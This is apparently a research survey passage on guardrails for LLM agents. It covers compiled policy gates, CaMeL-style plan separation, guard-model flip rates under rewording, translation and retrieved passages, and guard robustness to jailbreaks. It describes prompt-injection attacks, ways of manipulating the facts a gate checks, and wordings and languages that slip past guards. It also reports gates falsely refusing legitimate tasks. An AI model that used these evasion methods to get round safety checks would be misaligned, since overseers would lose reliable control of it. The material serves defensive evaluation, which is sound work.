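Companies usually write their policies in prose, which takes work to turn into rules. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a gate with rules in the formal language Lean. Software drafted the rules and people corrected them, producing 45 rules for 43 tools. They cover only the parts of three customer-service policies that a gate can enforce. *Soteria* (2026) reports that formalising each of its three sets of policies took a few hours, and that its team still had to correct wrong rules and add missing ones while auditing the results.

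*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) automates more of the process. Its compiler runs once per policy version, on the operator's own machines. It splits the policy into clauses, and a 26-billion-parameter open-weight model proposes rules for each clause in five separate runs. Ordinary code then repairs or rejects rules that cannot work, and a majority vote across the runs decides which remaining rules to keep. The compiler stores each rule with its source sentence, so an auditor can trace a refusal back to the policy.

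The model can only choose conditions from a fixed vocabulary that a person programmed beforehand. The vocabulary has 34 conditions for the three customer-service domains the team worked on. For example, the model turned "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" into a rule that blocks the flight-change tool when the cabin is basic economy. The code confirmed that this tool exists and accepts the reservation number the condition needs.

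The compiler repaired or rejected 29 of 79 proposals for an airline (37%) and 7 of 53 for a retailer (13%) because of structural faults. For example, a retail policy required the agent to identify the customer at the start of a conversation, and the model proposed blocking every tool until the agent had done so. This would have made every conversation impossible, because the blocked tools included the two lookup tools that identify customers. The compiler removed those two tools from the rule. After the vote and the merging of duplicates, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained. In a separate trial without any of these checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not function.

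A rule can run without error and still enforce a policy incorrectly. A telecom policy told the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the compiled rule blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues catch such errors by replaying old conversations against the new rules. The replay flagged this rule because it would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in conversations that ended successfully.

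At runtime, the gate takes its facts from tool results and the user's messages, never from the agent's claims. If a fact is missing, a rule that forbids an action lets the call through, while a rule that requires a condition blocks it. The compiler therefore defaults to rules that require a condition for confirmations and authorisations. A decision takes about 3 microseconds on average and needs no model call.

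### Compiled rules against a model-based verifier

The main test used 50 airline tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, with five attempts at each. Yu and colleagues compared their gate with an LLM verifier that read the whole conversation before each change to the database. The verifier was their reimplementation of PolicyGuard, a published system.

| Check | Attempts that succeeded | Tasks completed in all five attempts | Mean time per conversation |
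|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.2% | 20.0% | 20.1 s |
| Compiled rules | 47.6% | 32.0% | 21.3 s |
| LLM verifier | 47.2% | 38.0% | 37.1 s |

Conversations with the verifier took 74% longer and needed 347 extra model calls in total. The success rates are too uncertain to rank the two methods. The verifier's rate minus the gate's has a 95% confidence interval of −5.6 to +4.8 percentage points. The verifier led by six points in the share of tasks completed in all five attempts, with an interval of −6 to +18. The gate's success rate was 8.4 points higher than with no check, but that interval also includes zero (−1.2 to +18.0). The intervals for its gains in the share of tasks completed in all of two, three or four attempts exclude zero. With a local model as the verifier, the share of tasks completed in all five attempts fell to 16%.

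The evidence on policy violations is stronger. Yu and colleagues counted violations with a separate, hand-written set of rules. Without a gate, 234 of the airline agent's 353 changes broke a rule (66.3%), compared with 3 of 116 with the gate (2.6%). Many of the violations were changes made without a fresh confirmation from the customer. When one "yes" is allowed to cover several announced changes, the rate without the gate drops to 36.8%. In retail, violations fell from 30.8% of changes without the gate to 6.9% with it, while task success went from 52.4% to 50.2%, a difference well within the margin of error.

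The compiler found no rules in two of the eight sections of the airline policy and four of the twelve retail sections. Of the 40 retail violations that got through, 21 involved two clauses the compiler had missed, one on where a refund may go and one on exchanging an item for itself. Another 14 involved the confirmation clause, mostly because the compiler had not applied it to the tool that changes a customer's address.

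Some rules were too broad. The airline's policy lets basic-economy passengers upgrade their cabin on the same flights, but the compiled rule blocked these upgrades too. An audit found at least four such false refusals. The hand-written rules contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets could not have revealed it. Outsiders cannot rerun the compiler because the software is proprietary, but the team has published the rules.

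### The cost of refusing unfamiliar targets

Yu and colleagues also tested the gate on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in the material an agent reads. AgentDojo supplies no written policies, so the team wrote one for each of its four settings. The main banking rule allows payments only to people the user has named or people in the transaction history.

| Setting | Attacks succeeding, no gate | Attacks succeeding, gate | Harmless tasks completed, no gate | Harmless tasks completed, gate |
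|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Office files and e-mail | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |

How much useful work a fixed rule blocks depends on where ordinary tasks get their targets. Bank customers usually name the person they want to pay or have paid that person before. In Slack, a user may ask the agent to summarise an article that a colleague has posted, and the agent has to find the link by reading. A rule that allows only targets the user has named cannot distinguish that link from one an attacker has planted, so in Slack it blocks most of the useful work along with the attacks.

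Progent, an earlier system, has an LLM write a new policy for each task instead. In the team's rerun on the banking tasks, it let 5.6% of attacks succeed and completed 62.5% of harmless tasks. Most of its failures came from requests that don't name the recipient, such as paying a bill "like last month", so the policy had nothing to check the account number against.

### Logic rules, ordinary code and a language model

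The verifier in the NOMOS comparison had to infer the facts from a conversation. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) instead gave three judges the same structured facts about tools and tasks: a set of logic rules, ordinary code with risk scores and hand-written conditions, and the 120-billion-parameter model gpt-oss-120b with the policy in its prompt.

A logic rule derives a conclusion when all its conditions hold. For example, a rule might block an action if the agent has read private data, the next call would send data outside and the task does not permit this. Such rules matter because tools that are safe alone can be dangerous in sequence. In one of the paper's cases, an agent reads records from a database and then updates a project on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Together, these steps can send private records to an outside service.

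All three judges were right in all 20 runtime scenarios. This is weak evidence of their relative accuracy, because the team designed the scenarios and the rules together. The F1 scores also imply that only six of the 20 scenarios were legitimate. Even if those six were a random sample of real tasks, a judge that made no errors on them could still have a false-positive rate of up to 39%, at 95% confidence.

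Without the policy's rules for sequences, the ordinary code missed four dangerous workflows. Without explicit rules in its prompt, the LLM wrongly blocked four of the six legitimate scenarios and allowed one dangerous one. Its accuracy was 75%, barely better than the 70% it would have scored by blocking everything. The policy therefore mattered more than whether code or an LLM applied it, though the LLM used over 3,000 tokens per decision.

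In a separate test, the judges decided which of 16 tools to admit before any were used. Using tool descriptions and trial runs, each judge rejected six of the eight malicious tools and none of the harmless ones. When they also had an analysis of the source code, the logic rules and the LLM each rejected seven malicious tools and two harmless ones, while the ordinary code rejected all eight malicious tools and five harmless ones. Better evidence can cause false alarms when a legitimate tool has powerful functions.

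### Separating the plan from untrusted data

A gate can also base its decision on where each value in a tool call came from. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) tracks this throughout a task. One LLM, the planner, receives the user's trusted request and writes a short program. A second, quarantined LLM reads untrusted material but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program and tags every value with its source and the people who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy function checks the arguments and their tags, then allows or refuses the call.

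A user might ask an agent to find Bob's address in a chat channel and send him the time of a meeting. The program reads the messages, has the quarantined model extract the address, and sends the note. An attacker's message in the channel cannot add a step that deletes files, because the planner never reads it. The message can still cause the quarantined model to return the attacker's address. The tag marks that address as untrusted, so the policy can block the note. But Bob's real address would carry the same tag, which creates the same difficulty as in Slack.

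CaMeL also reduces the number of tasks an agent completes. Yu and colleagues report that the agent completed 77% of tasks with CaMeL in its main configuration and 84% without it. Across six model configurations, the loss ranged from 3 to 32 percentage points.

CaMeL checks each call only when the program reaches it. If a plan disconnects a computer without the required approval, the agent may complete all the earlier steps before the policy stops it. CaMeLoT checks the order of steps before the program starts and sends a plan that fails the check back to the planner with an explanation. It can also require that a plan eventually does something, such as closing every open ticket. Because it simplifies loops, it may reject some safe plans.

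Later studies have found further weaknesses. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which tests a formally defined alternative on banking tasks, reports gaps in CaMeL's defences and finds that some kinds of task require weaker protection. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses an agent of this design that handles private notes. An attacker who can see the arguments of its refused requests can learn about the notes. Showing only the name of the refused tool avoids this leak. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends the separation to agents that operate ordinary desktop programs, where tasks are much harder to plan in advance and success depended mainly on the quality of the planner.

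### Harm within the rules

A correct rule can still allow a harmful call. In 8 of 288 banking attacks on the gated agent, the agent made the payment the attacker had ordered but sent it to someone in the user's transaction history. The benchmark did not count these attacks as successful, but the user still lost money. With Llama 3.3 70B instead, this happened in 11 of 140 attacks and cost $41,250, most of it in four payments of $10,000. In one travel task, the same model e-mailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named. The rule permitted the recipient and did not examine the contents. A guard model could examine them, but its verdict would again depend on the wording.

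An attacker can also defeat a gate by manipulating the facts it checks. If an attacker sends the user a small payment, the attacker may appear in the transaction history, and the banking rule would then accept them as a known recipient. AgentDojo's attacks cannot create transactions, so its banking result of zero does not cover this attack. In the shop, the refund rule would treat someone who signs in with a stolen password as the rightful customer. A developer can reduce these risks by requiring an earlier outgoing payment to the recipient or a fresh confirmation from the user.

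Untrusted material can also influence a decision without containing a command. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) uses the example of an agent that ranks products or reviews a paper. The agent must read the material to do its job, and an attacker can write that material to win a better ranking. The agent may then buy the top product with a call that satisfies every rule on price and seller.

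Some harms involve no tool call, so a tool-call gate cannot catch them. In four of the five travel attacks that succeeded against the gate, the attacker only wanted the agent to recommend a particular hotel. Dangerous medical advice likewise appears in the assistant's reply.

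## Reworded and translated requests

Customers phrase the same complaint in many ways, and some write in Turkish or Amharic. A guard model takes the message as input, so its verdict can change with the wording even when the request stays the same. The shop's refund rule is not affected by the wording because it never receives the message.

### The flip rate and the placebo

To calculate the flip rate, a tester gives a guard N texts and a reworded version of each:

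flip rate = (number of texts i for which g(xᵢ) ≠ g(xᵢ′)) / N,

where xᵢ is the original, xᵢ′ the reworded version and g the guard's verdict.

Some of those verdicts would have changed anyway. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) repeated identical questions to two hosted models acting as judges at temperature zero and found flip rates of 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, the rate for four hosted judges ranged from 0.13% to 9.7%. The changes were concentrated in close calls. The study's main judge flipped about 5% of its verdicts overall, but about 40% on items where its verdict changed at least once.

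A placebo separates this noise from the effect of wording. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, add a trailing space to each request and collapse any double spaces, which leaves every word in place. They then calculate

placebo-adjusted flip rate = flip rate after rewording − flip rate after the placebo.

Subtracting the placebo rate can make an apparently serious weakness look small. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b changed 14.9% of its verdicts when a person reworded the test requests and 12.7% after the placebo, so the rewording accounts for only 2.2 points.

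The subtraction is slightly too generous to noisy guards. Suppose rewording truly changes a share e of verdicts, and noise independently reverses a share q. A verdict then ends up different if exactly one of the two happens, so

flip rate = e(1 − q) + (1 − e)q = q + e(1 − 2q).

Subtracting the noise rate q leaves e(1 − 2q), which is smaller than the true effect e. With q at 12.7%, the measured 2.2 points correspond to a true effect of about 2.9 points. The gap is larger if noise and rewording affect the same borderline cases, which seems likely. The correction is negligible for a guard with little noise.

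The placebo rate includes more than run-to-run variation, because an extra space changes the tokens the model receives and can flip even a deterministic guard's decision. Operators should look at the raw rate as well as the adjusted one, since a flip caused by a stray space can still block a customer.

Testers can't tell from the flip rate or the false-positive rate whether the guard got better or worse. If rewording 1,000 harmless requests causes a guard to block 50 it had allowed and allow 50 it had blocked, 100 decisions have changed. The flip rate is therefore 10%, but the false-positive rate is the same as before. Testers need labels to distinguish the two kinds of flip.

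### Guard scores for sentences with the same meaning

In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested six guards: two sizes each of Llama Guard 3, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 and Google's ShieldGemma. They reworded the assistant's answers rather than the users' requests. Each guard scored answers for safety from 0 to 1, with a threshold of 0.5.

Pinneri and Louizos built most of the paraphrases automatically. The 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen 1.5 answered prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset on implicit hate speech, then rephrased its own answers. The same model judged whether each new version kept the meaning, and the researchers discarded any that failed. They also used two sets of sentences that people wrote and checked, one of refusals and one of expressions of agreement.

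The refusals are the most convincing part of the evidence, because declining to answer is safe whatever the user asked. The larger Llama Guard gave every refusal in the set an average score of at least 0.959. "I am sorry, I cannot assist with that" averaged 0.981, but on at least one prompt its score differed by 0.96 from that of a longer standard refusal.

For the automatic paraphrases, Pinneri and Louizos grouped the original answers by score and counted a flip if any paraphrase crossed the threshold.

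| Guard | Flips, original scored 0 to 0.25 (unsafe) | Flips, original scored 0.25 to 0.75 | Flips, original scored 0.75 to 1 (safe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian, 8 billion | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian, 2 billion | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
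| ShieldGemma, 2 billion | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

Answers that a guard scored as clearly safe almost never flipped to unsafe, while a third to three-quarters of those it scored as clearly unsafe flipped to safe. Flips from unsafe to safe are more dangerous, but several features of the test inflate the figures.

If a set counts as flipped when any of its paraphrases crosses the threshold, the flip rate can be high even when each paraphrase rarely crosses it. If each of ten paraphrases had an independent 5% chance of crossing, about 40% of sets would contain a flip. There was no placebo. Round percentages such as 50, 60 and 75 suggest that few answers fell in the unsafe group. Some of those answers may have scored unusually low by chance, and almost any rewording would then raise their scores.

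The equivalence check was also weak. On a standard benchmark of sentence pairs, only 64% of the pairs that the Qwen model accepted met the team's standard for similar meaning. Accepting only pairs with a model confidence of at least 95% raised this to 83%. One of the paper's examples pairs "Don't let anyone in", which scored 0.21, with "Prevent any unauthorized access", which scored 0.90. The second sentence permits authorised visitors, so some difference in how a guard treats the two is reasonable.

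*Know Thy Judge* (2025) found smaller effects when it rewrote model answers as bullet points, news reports or stories. The changes had almost no effect on human raters in its data. Bullet points slightly improved every judge's accuracy. The story style led some judges to pass more unsafe answers, but it led Llama Guard to flag more safe ones, raising its false-positive rate by six points.

### Training a guard to agree with itself

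Pinneri and Louizos propose to repair the problem with the same kind of paraphrase sets, without any human labels. The guard scores every sentence in a set. The software picks one target score for the whole set, and training adjusts a small number of added weights to minimise the average distance from it:

loss = (1/n) × Σ |pᵢ − target|,

where pᵢ is the score of paraphrase i and n the number of paraphrases.

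The choice of target matters a great deal. Suppose five versions of an answer score 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.80 and 0.90. The guard considers three of them unsafe, but the mean is 0.55, so training towards the mean would teach it to pass all five. The team's method first converts the scores to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and measures how lopsided they are from the quartiles Q₁, Q₂ and Q₃:

skewness = (Q₁ + Q₃ − 2Q₂) / (Q₃ − Q₁).

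Here the quartile scores are 0.35, 0.40 and 0.80, which gives a skewness of about 0.79. Because a few high scores skew the set upwards, the method uses the 25th percentile, 0.35, as the target, and the guard learns to flag all five. If a few low scores skew the set downwards, the target is the 75th percentile. For roughly symmetrical sets, it is the slightly cautious 40th percentile.

After this training, the flip rate averaged over the three score groups fell by between 45% and 81%, depending on the guard. For the larger Llama Guard, it fell from 44.5% to 24.7%. This average weights the three groups equally regardless of size, so 44.5% is not the share of all answers that flipped before training. Accuracy on BeaverTails, a benchmark with human safety labels, rose by an average of 1.6 percentage points (the paper's figure of about 2.5% is the relative increase). Individual results ranged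 from a loss of 0.1 points to a gain of 3.3.

Training towards the mean often reduced flips further, but it lowered accuracy because it pushed scores upwards until some guards rated almost nothing as clearly unsafe. A low flip rate doesn't show that a guard is accurate, since a guard that passes everything has a flip rate of zero. Even after the better training, the smaller version of ShieldGemma was right on only 49% of the benchmark, although its average flip rate fell to 6.5%.

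The repair also has drawbacks. Pinneri and Louizos tested the guards on styles absent from training, including legal jargon, mock Shakespeare and pirate talk. Most flip rates fell, but they rose for three of the six guards among answers first scored as clearly safe. For the larger Granite Guardian, that rate rose from 18.9% to 26.9%. Both Granite models also became less well calibrated, meaning that their scores matched how often they were right less closely, while the Llama and ShieldGemma models became better calibrated.

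Because the training targets come from the guard's own scores, training can lead the guard to the wrong answer. In one of the paper's examples, a sentence hostile to the Mexican flag scored 0.21 and a pirate version of it scored 0.85. After training, the scores were much closer, at 0.56 and 0.44, but they were still on opposite sides of the threshold, and the original sentence now passes.

Rescaling the scores afterwards is an easier fix, but it cannot remove flips. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a constant, which moves scores towards or away from 0.5 but never across it. The paper reports that this cut ShieldGemma's flip rate in the middle group from 50% to 3%. Since no verdict changed, the drop must come from answers moving between groups.

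### Harmless documents around the same request

The text around a request can also change while the request keeps the same wording, as happens when an application sends the guard the user's question together with retrieved documents.

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested how adding retrieved passages affects the judgments of Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4 and of gpt-oss with 20 and 120 billion parameters. The study used 6,795 harmful requests from seven public collections and a keyword search to find the five best-matching passages in the English Wikipedia for each request. The guards judged each request alone, then with the passages attached. In a second test, they judged 54,179 answers from eight language models, again with and without the passages in the user's message.

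| Check | Range of flip rates | Average | Flips from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| On requests | 3% to 24% | 10.9% | 72% |
| On answers | 5% to 15% | 8.4% | 64% of 150 that the team labelled by hand |

This study has no placebo, but for requests, the direction of the changes in verdict compensates for that. If noise alone caused the changes, a change from right to wrong would be as likely as the reverse. Llama Guard 4 changed its verdict on 24% of the requests, and about 90% of those changes were from right to wrong. Its miss rate therefore rose by about 24 × (0.9 − 0.1), or 19 percentage points. The passages raised the miss rate by an average of 7.3 points across the five guards.

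One passage caused most of the effect, and increasing the number to ten added little. Random passages generally changed the guards' verdicts less often than relevant ones did, although the reverse was true for Llama Guard 4. A different search method lowered the rates without changing the pattern.

She and her colleagues then repeated the test with 1,569 harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. The input guards changed their verdicts about 14% of the time, but this time only a third of the changes were for the worse, and false alarms fell overall. Encyclopaedia text apparently makes the guards more likely to judge a request "safe", which reduces errors on harmless requests but causes the guards to miss harmful ones. The researchers suggest that guards may associate informative prose with harmless content, or that they default to "safe" when the input is complicated.

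Two simple remedies helped little. Giving gpt-oss-120b more room to reason lowered its flip rate by about 0.5 percentage points on requests and 1.5 on answers. The smaller gpt-oss ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict in about 20% of cases. Telling the guards to ignore retrieved passages reduced flips for three of the five guards when they checked requests and for all five when they checked answers. But for four of the five, a larger share of the remaining flips on requests was harmful.

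An application can avoid much of this by checking the customer's message before it adds any documents. The documents still need their own check for planted instructions.

### LinguaGuardBench and the language of the user

Demirkiran and Ernstberger, of the security company Kontext, studied guards that approve or block an agent's next tool call. Their benchmark, LinguaGuardBench, contains 1,220 labelled steps from AgentDojo, 868 of them safe and 352 unsafe. Each step includes the user's instruction, what the agent has done so far and the call it now proposes. Versions of a step differ only in the instruction and have the same correct verdict, so a change in the guard's verdict cannot be due to a different action.

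The team translated the instructions into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic. It also made six English versions: one with typing errors, four written by a model in different styles, and one written by a person. Every version had to keep the names, dates, amounts and web addresses, and none could add urgency or permission. Two models from different families checked that the task was the same in each version. The team ran most of the hosted guards three times per condition.

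The table gives results for 11 of the 19 guards, in percentage points except for the placebo rate. The two middle columns pool the six rewordings and all the languages tested. The last two columns show the largest change in any one language.

| Guard | Placebo flip rate | English rewording, above placebo | Translation, above placebo | Largest loss of recall | Largest rise in false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
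| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0 | 0.0 | None | None |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.7% | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| GLM 5.2 | 6.1% | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | None |
| Qwen 3.8, 27 billion | 0.7% | 0.0 | 0.0 | None | 0.2 |
| Nemotron 3.5, 30 billion | 4.2% | 0.5 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 5.0 |
| Nemotron Nano, 9 billion | 1.2% | 0.5 | 1.8 | 7.4 | None |
| Nemotron 3 Nano, 4 billion | 3.8% | 1.4 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| TS-Guard, 7.6 billion | 4.5% | 1.4 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 3.6 |
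| Safiron, 8 billion | 0.4% | 1.3 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 0.5 |
| AgentDoG, 4 billion | 2.4% | 1.8 | 4.3 | None | 1.5 |
| ShieldAgent, 7 billion | 1.6% | 3.5 | 7.7 | 1.4 | None |

Rewording in English had little effect. No general-purpose model exceeded its placebo by more than 1.4 points on average across six kinds of rewording, although individual kinds reached 2.3. The last four guards in the table, which their developers trained specifically to judge agents, moved by 1.3 to 3.5 points.

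Translation had a larger effect, especially for rarer languages. Among nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, the average adjusted flip rate was 1.5 points in French, 2.1 in German, 3.1 in Turkish, 4.2 in Swahili and 4.4 in Amharic. The purpose-built guards were the most sensitive. ShieldAgent changed 12.1% of its verdicts in Swahili, but it raised fewer false alarms in every foreign language than in English.

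The kind of error tended to depend on the guard's size. Nemotron 3.5 blocked 33.8% of the safe steps with English instructions and about 38.8% with Amharic ones. The 9-billion-parameter Nemotron Nano instead missed more attacks in Amharic, where its recall fell by 7.4 points. It was a poor guard even in English, catching only 54% of attacks. Every statistically significant loss of recall was in a guard with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

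The average change understates the effect on some users. TS-Guard changed 9.3% of its verdicts in Turkish overall, but on one Turkish request for a highly rated hotel in Paris, the share of steps it blocked rose from 12% to 92%, so an agent could hardly complete the task. Long lists of numbered tasks caused similar jumps in several guards.

Gemini's verdicts were perfectly stable because it decided from the agent's history and the proposed call alone. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger removed the user's instruction from its prompt, its verdict stayed the same in all 3,660 comparisons. A guard that ignores the instruction cannot misread it in Turkish, but it also cannot use it to distinguish a payment the customer requested from one an attacker requested. The benchmark rarely tests this ability because the agent's own notes often restate the task.

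Those notes may also explain some of the flips. In about 60% of the steps, the history or the agent's reasoning repeated most of the instruction's content words in English. TS-Guard flipped more often on these steps, perhaps because the Turkish instruction no longer matched its English restatement. Nemotron 3.5 flipped more often on the others, perhaps because it treated the foreign instruction itself as suspicious. Both explanations came after the results, as the team had predicted that flips would concentrate on steps without a restatement. The mismatch is also partly a product of the test, since an agent serving a Turkish customer might write its notes in Turkish and read Turkish e-mails.

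The evidence is good for such a new benchmark, but it has gaps. A security company has an interest in finding weaknesses, but the team registered its main predictions in advance and released its data. All 1,220 steps come from 58 instructions, so the published confidence intervals are probably too narrow. Nobody on the team reads Swahili or Amharic, and one of the checking models initially accepted only 51 of the 58 Amharic translations as equivalent. The benchmark tested Claude and GLM only in German, French and Turkish, so it doesn't show how stable they are in rarer languages.

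### Translated content and translated refusals

A guard that judges the text itself has a harder task, because translation changes the words it judges. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, found that every family of guards scored highest in English. The 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard reached an F1 of 97.3 out of 100 in English, but according to the paper, such scores overstate performance in languages with little training data. *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, a Mozilla.ai blog post that tested guardrails on answers for a humanitarian service, found that scores differed between English and Farsi under identical policies.

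A guardrail may not need training on every language it covers. *CREST* (2025) groups 100 languages by similarity and picks one or two with plentiful data from each group, 13 in all. It translates its labelled examples into those 13 languages and trains a multilingual encoder on them, relying on the encoder to generalize to the other 87.

Papers about "guardrails" in other languages sometimes test the main model's trained refusals rather than a separate guard model, and the two kinds of test give different results. In the original tests with MultiJail, an older collection of harmful prompts, models gave more unsafe answers in rarer languages. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeated the test on 13 models from 2025 and 2026 in ten languages. For the frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the difference between common and rare languages was within one percentage point. *Why Do Safety Guardrails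 Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) used the same prompts on 61 model configurations, and 22 of them were more vulnerable in English than in the rare languages. Neither finding shows that a small guard model placed in front of one of these systems will be equally consistent across languages.

### What each guard has to judge

These studies seem to disagree about whether rewording matters, but they changed different parts of the guard's input.

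Pattern rules match only the wording of a request, so prompt-shield's regexes missed nearly all of the paraphrased injections. Content guards are trained on many phrasings, but they also have to infer a request's meaning from its wording. HiveTraceGuard-Pro, for example, missed far more of the harmful Russian requests when they were worded informally. Attackers can try different wordings to find ones that these defenses miss.

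In LinguaGuardBench, by contrast, rewording or translating the user's request does not change the strongest evidence, which is the agent's proposed call and the steps before it. If an agent that should be booking a hotel proposes to send a stranger the user's passport number, the guard can recognise the danger whether the user asked for the hotel politely, tersely or in German. The small effects of English rewording therefore apply to guards that judge a fixed action, and do not show that the same models would recognise a harmful question in any wording.

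The verdict on the same action also depends on how the operator words the rules. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) kept the agent's actions the same and reworded the safety policy without changing its content. This changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the judges' own noise. For three of the four models, the most disruptive edit was moving an exception elsewhere in the policy. Operators should therefore rerun their tests after rewording a policy, even if the rules haven't changed.

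The effect of a guard's size is harder to separate from the effect of its task. Pinneri and Louizos tested content guards with at most 9 billion parameters, while the most consistent guards in LinguaGuardBench were much more recent general models. Size alone does not protect a guard against added context, since the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4 changed its verdict on requests more often than its 8-billion-parameter predecessors. For a shop with Turkish customers, the relevant test is to run its own guard on its customers' original messages, the same messages with a stray space, and translations that a Turkish speaker has checked, all with labels that show which changes in verdict are errors.

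## Deliberate attacks on guardrails

An attacker deliberately words a request to get past the shop's guard, unlike a customer who makes a typing error or writes in Turkish. Some attacks tell the model to ignore its instructions or to play a role. Others invent a setting, such as a research project or a security audit, in which the request would be legitimate. Attackers also disguise text with unusual characters or codes, plant instructions in material that a tool returns, or spread a request over several messages.

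### Known attacks, new attacks and an attacker who adapts

The meaning of a high score depends on whether the tester takes attacks from a public collection, writes new ones, or brings in an adaptive attacker.

| Test | Source of the attacks | What a high score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Known collection | Published prompts, which the guard's developers may have trained on | The guard recognises attacks already in circulation |
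| New prompts | Prompts written for the test and not yet published | The guard recognises some attacks outside its training data |
| Adaptive attacker | A person or program that learns from each verdict | The guard withstood that attacker for that number of attempts |

Scores on known prompt collections can overstate a guard's robustness because developers train guards on the same public data. Even a guard that was not trained on the exact prompts may have learned the writing patterns of the people who wrote them.

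New prompts remove the first advantage, but the score still doesn't measure whether an attacker could reuse one of the attacks that got through. Suppose guard A misses 1 of 100 new attacks and guard B misses 10. If the attack that A missed used a disguise that works for any request, an attacker who discovers the disguise can get any request past A. If the ten attacks that B missed have nothing in common, each helps with only one request. A is then the weaker defence against this attacker, despite its better score.

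*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) cites adaptive attacks that succeeded nearly every time against leading safety-trained models, but these attacks targeted the models themselves, not separate guards. Young sent each guard a fixed list of prompts, so the experiment covers known and new attacks but not adaptive ones.

### Ten guards on public and new prompts

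Young tested ten openly available guard models on 1,445 prompts. Of these, 1,300 came from public sources: plainly worded harmful requests from the JailbreakBench collection, jailbreaks shared online in 2022 and 2023, a second set of jailbreaks, and ordinary conversations. Young wrote the other 145 for the study, and just over half of those present a harmful aim as part of a business task or academic research.

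Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3%, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, a drop of 57.2 percentage points. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young concludes that buyers should judge guards mainly by how well they generalise, not by overall accuracy. That would favour the IBM model.

The fall in accuracy from the public prompts to the new ones is a poor measure of generalisation, because the two sets contain very different shares of harmless prompts. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A guard that allowed every prompt would be right on 38.5% of the public prompts and 6.9% of the new ones, and this 31.6-point gap would come entirely from the difference in those shares.

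Recall avoids this problem. Young does not report it separately for public and new prompts, but the published totals are enough for an estimate. Qwen3Guard was right on 49 of the 145 new prompts. At most 10 of those were harmless, so it caught between 39 and 49 of the 135 harmful ones, or 29% to 36%. The same calculation gives these figures for eight of the guards:

| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Estimated recall, public | Estimated recall, new |
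|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 48–49% | 22–30% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 48–49% | 19–26% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 58–59% | 47–55% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
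| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Qwen3Guard also falls on this measure. LlamaGuard-3-8B's 26-point drop in accuracy almost disappears, because it caught only about a fifth of the harmful prompts in either set. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B caught about half in both. On these figures, the larger Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B is the better choice of the two Granite models, even though its much bigger gap between the sets suggests that it generalises worse. It caught about as many of the new attacks as the smaller model and was right on 88.0% of harmless prompts, against 65.7%.

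The smaller Granite model did poorly partly because it often failed to give a verdict. It correctly flagged 49.9% of all harmful prompts and allowed 12.5%. For the remaining 37.6%, the scoring software apparently found no verdict in the model's answers, which Young counted as errors. If so, an application that also blocked messages without a clear verdict would have stopped 87.5% of the harmful prompts, along with 34.3% of the harmless ones.

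In 11.1% of its responses, the model stopped acting as a guard and replied to the prompt as a chat assistant would, in one case by writing a fake news article. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of responses. Both figures come from an automated search for long, conversational replies, and Young checked only a sample by hand. The text reaches a user only if the application passes it on, but an application that checks for the word "unsafe" may let the original request through if the guard's reply doesn't contain it. A guard that can output only its verdict, like the compressed Llama Guard with its 20 remaining tokens, cannot write such a reply.

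### Contamination, style and disputed labels

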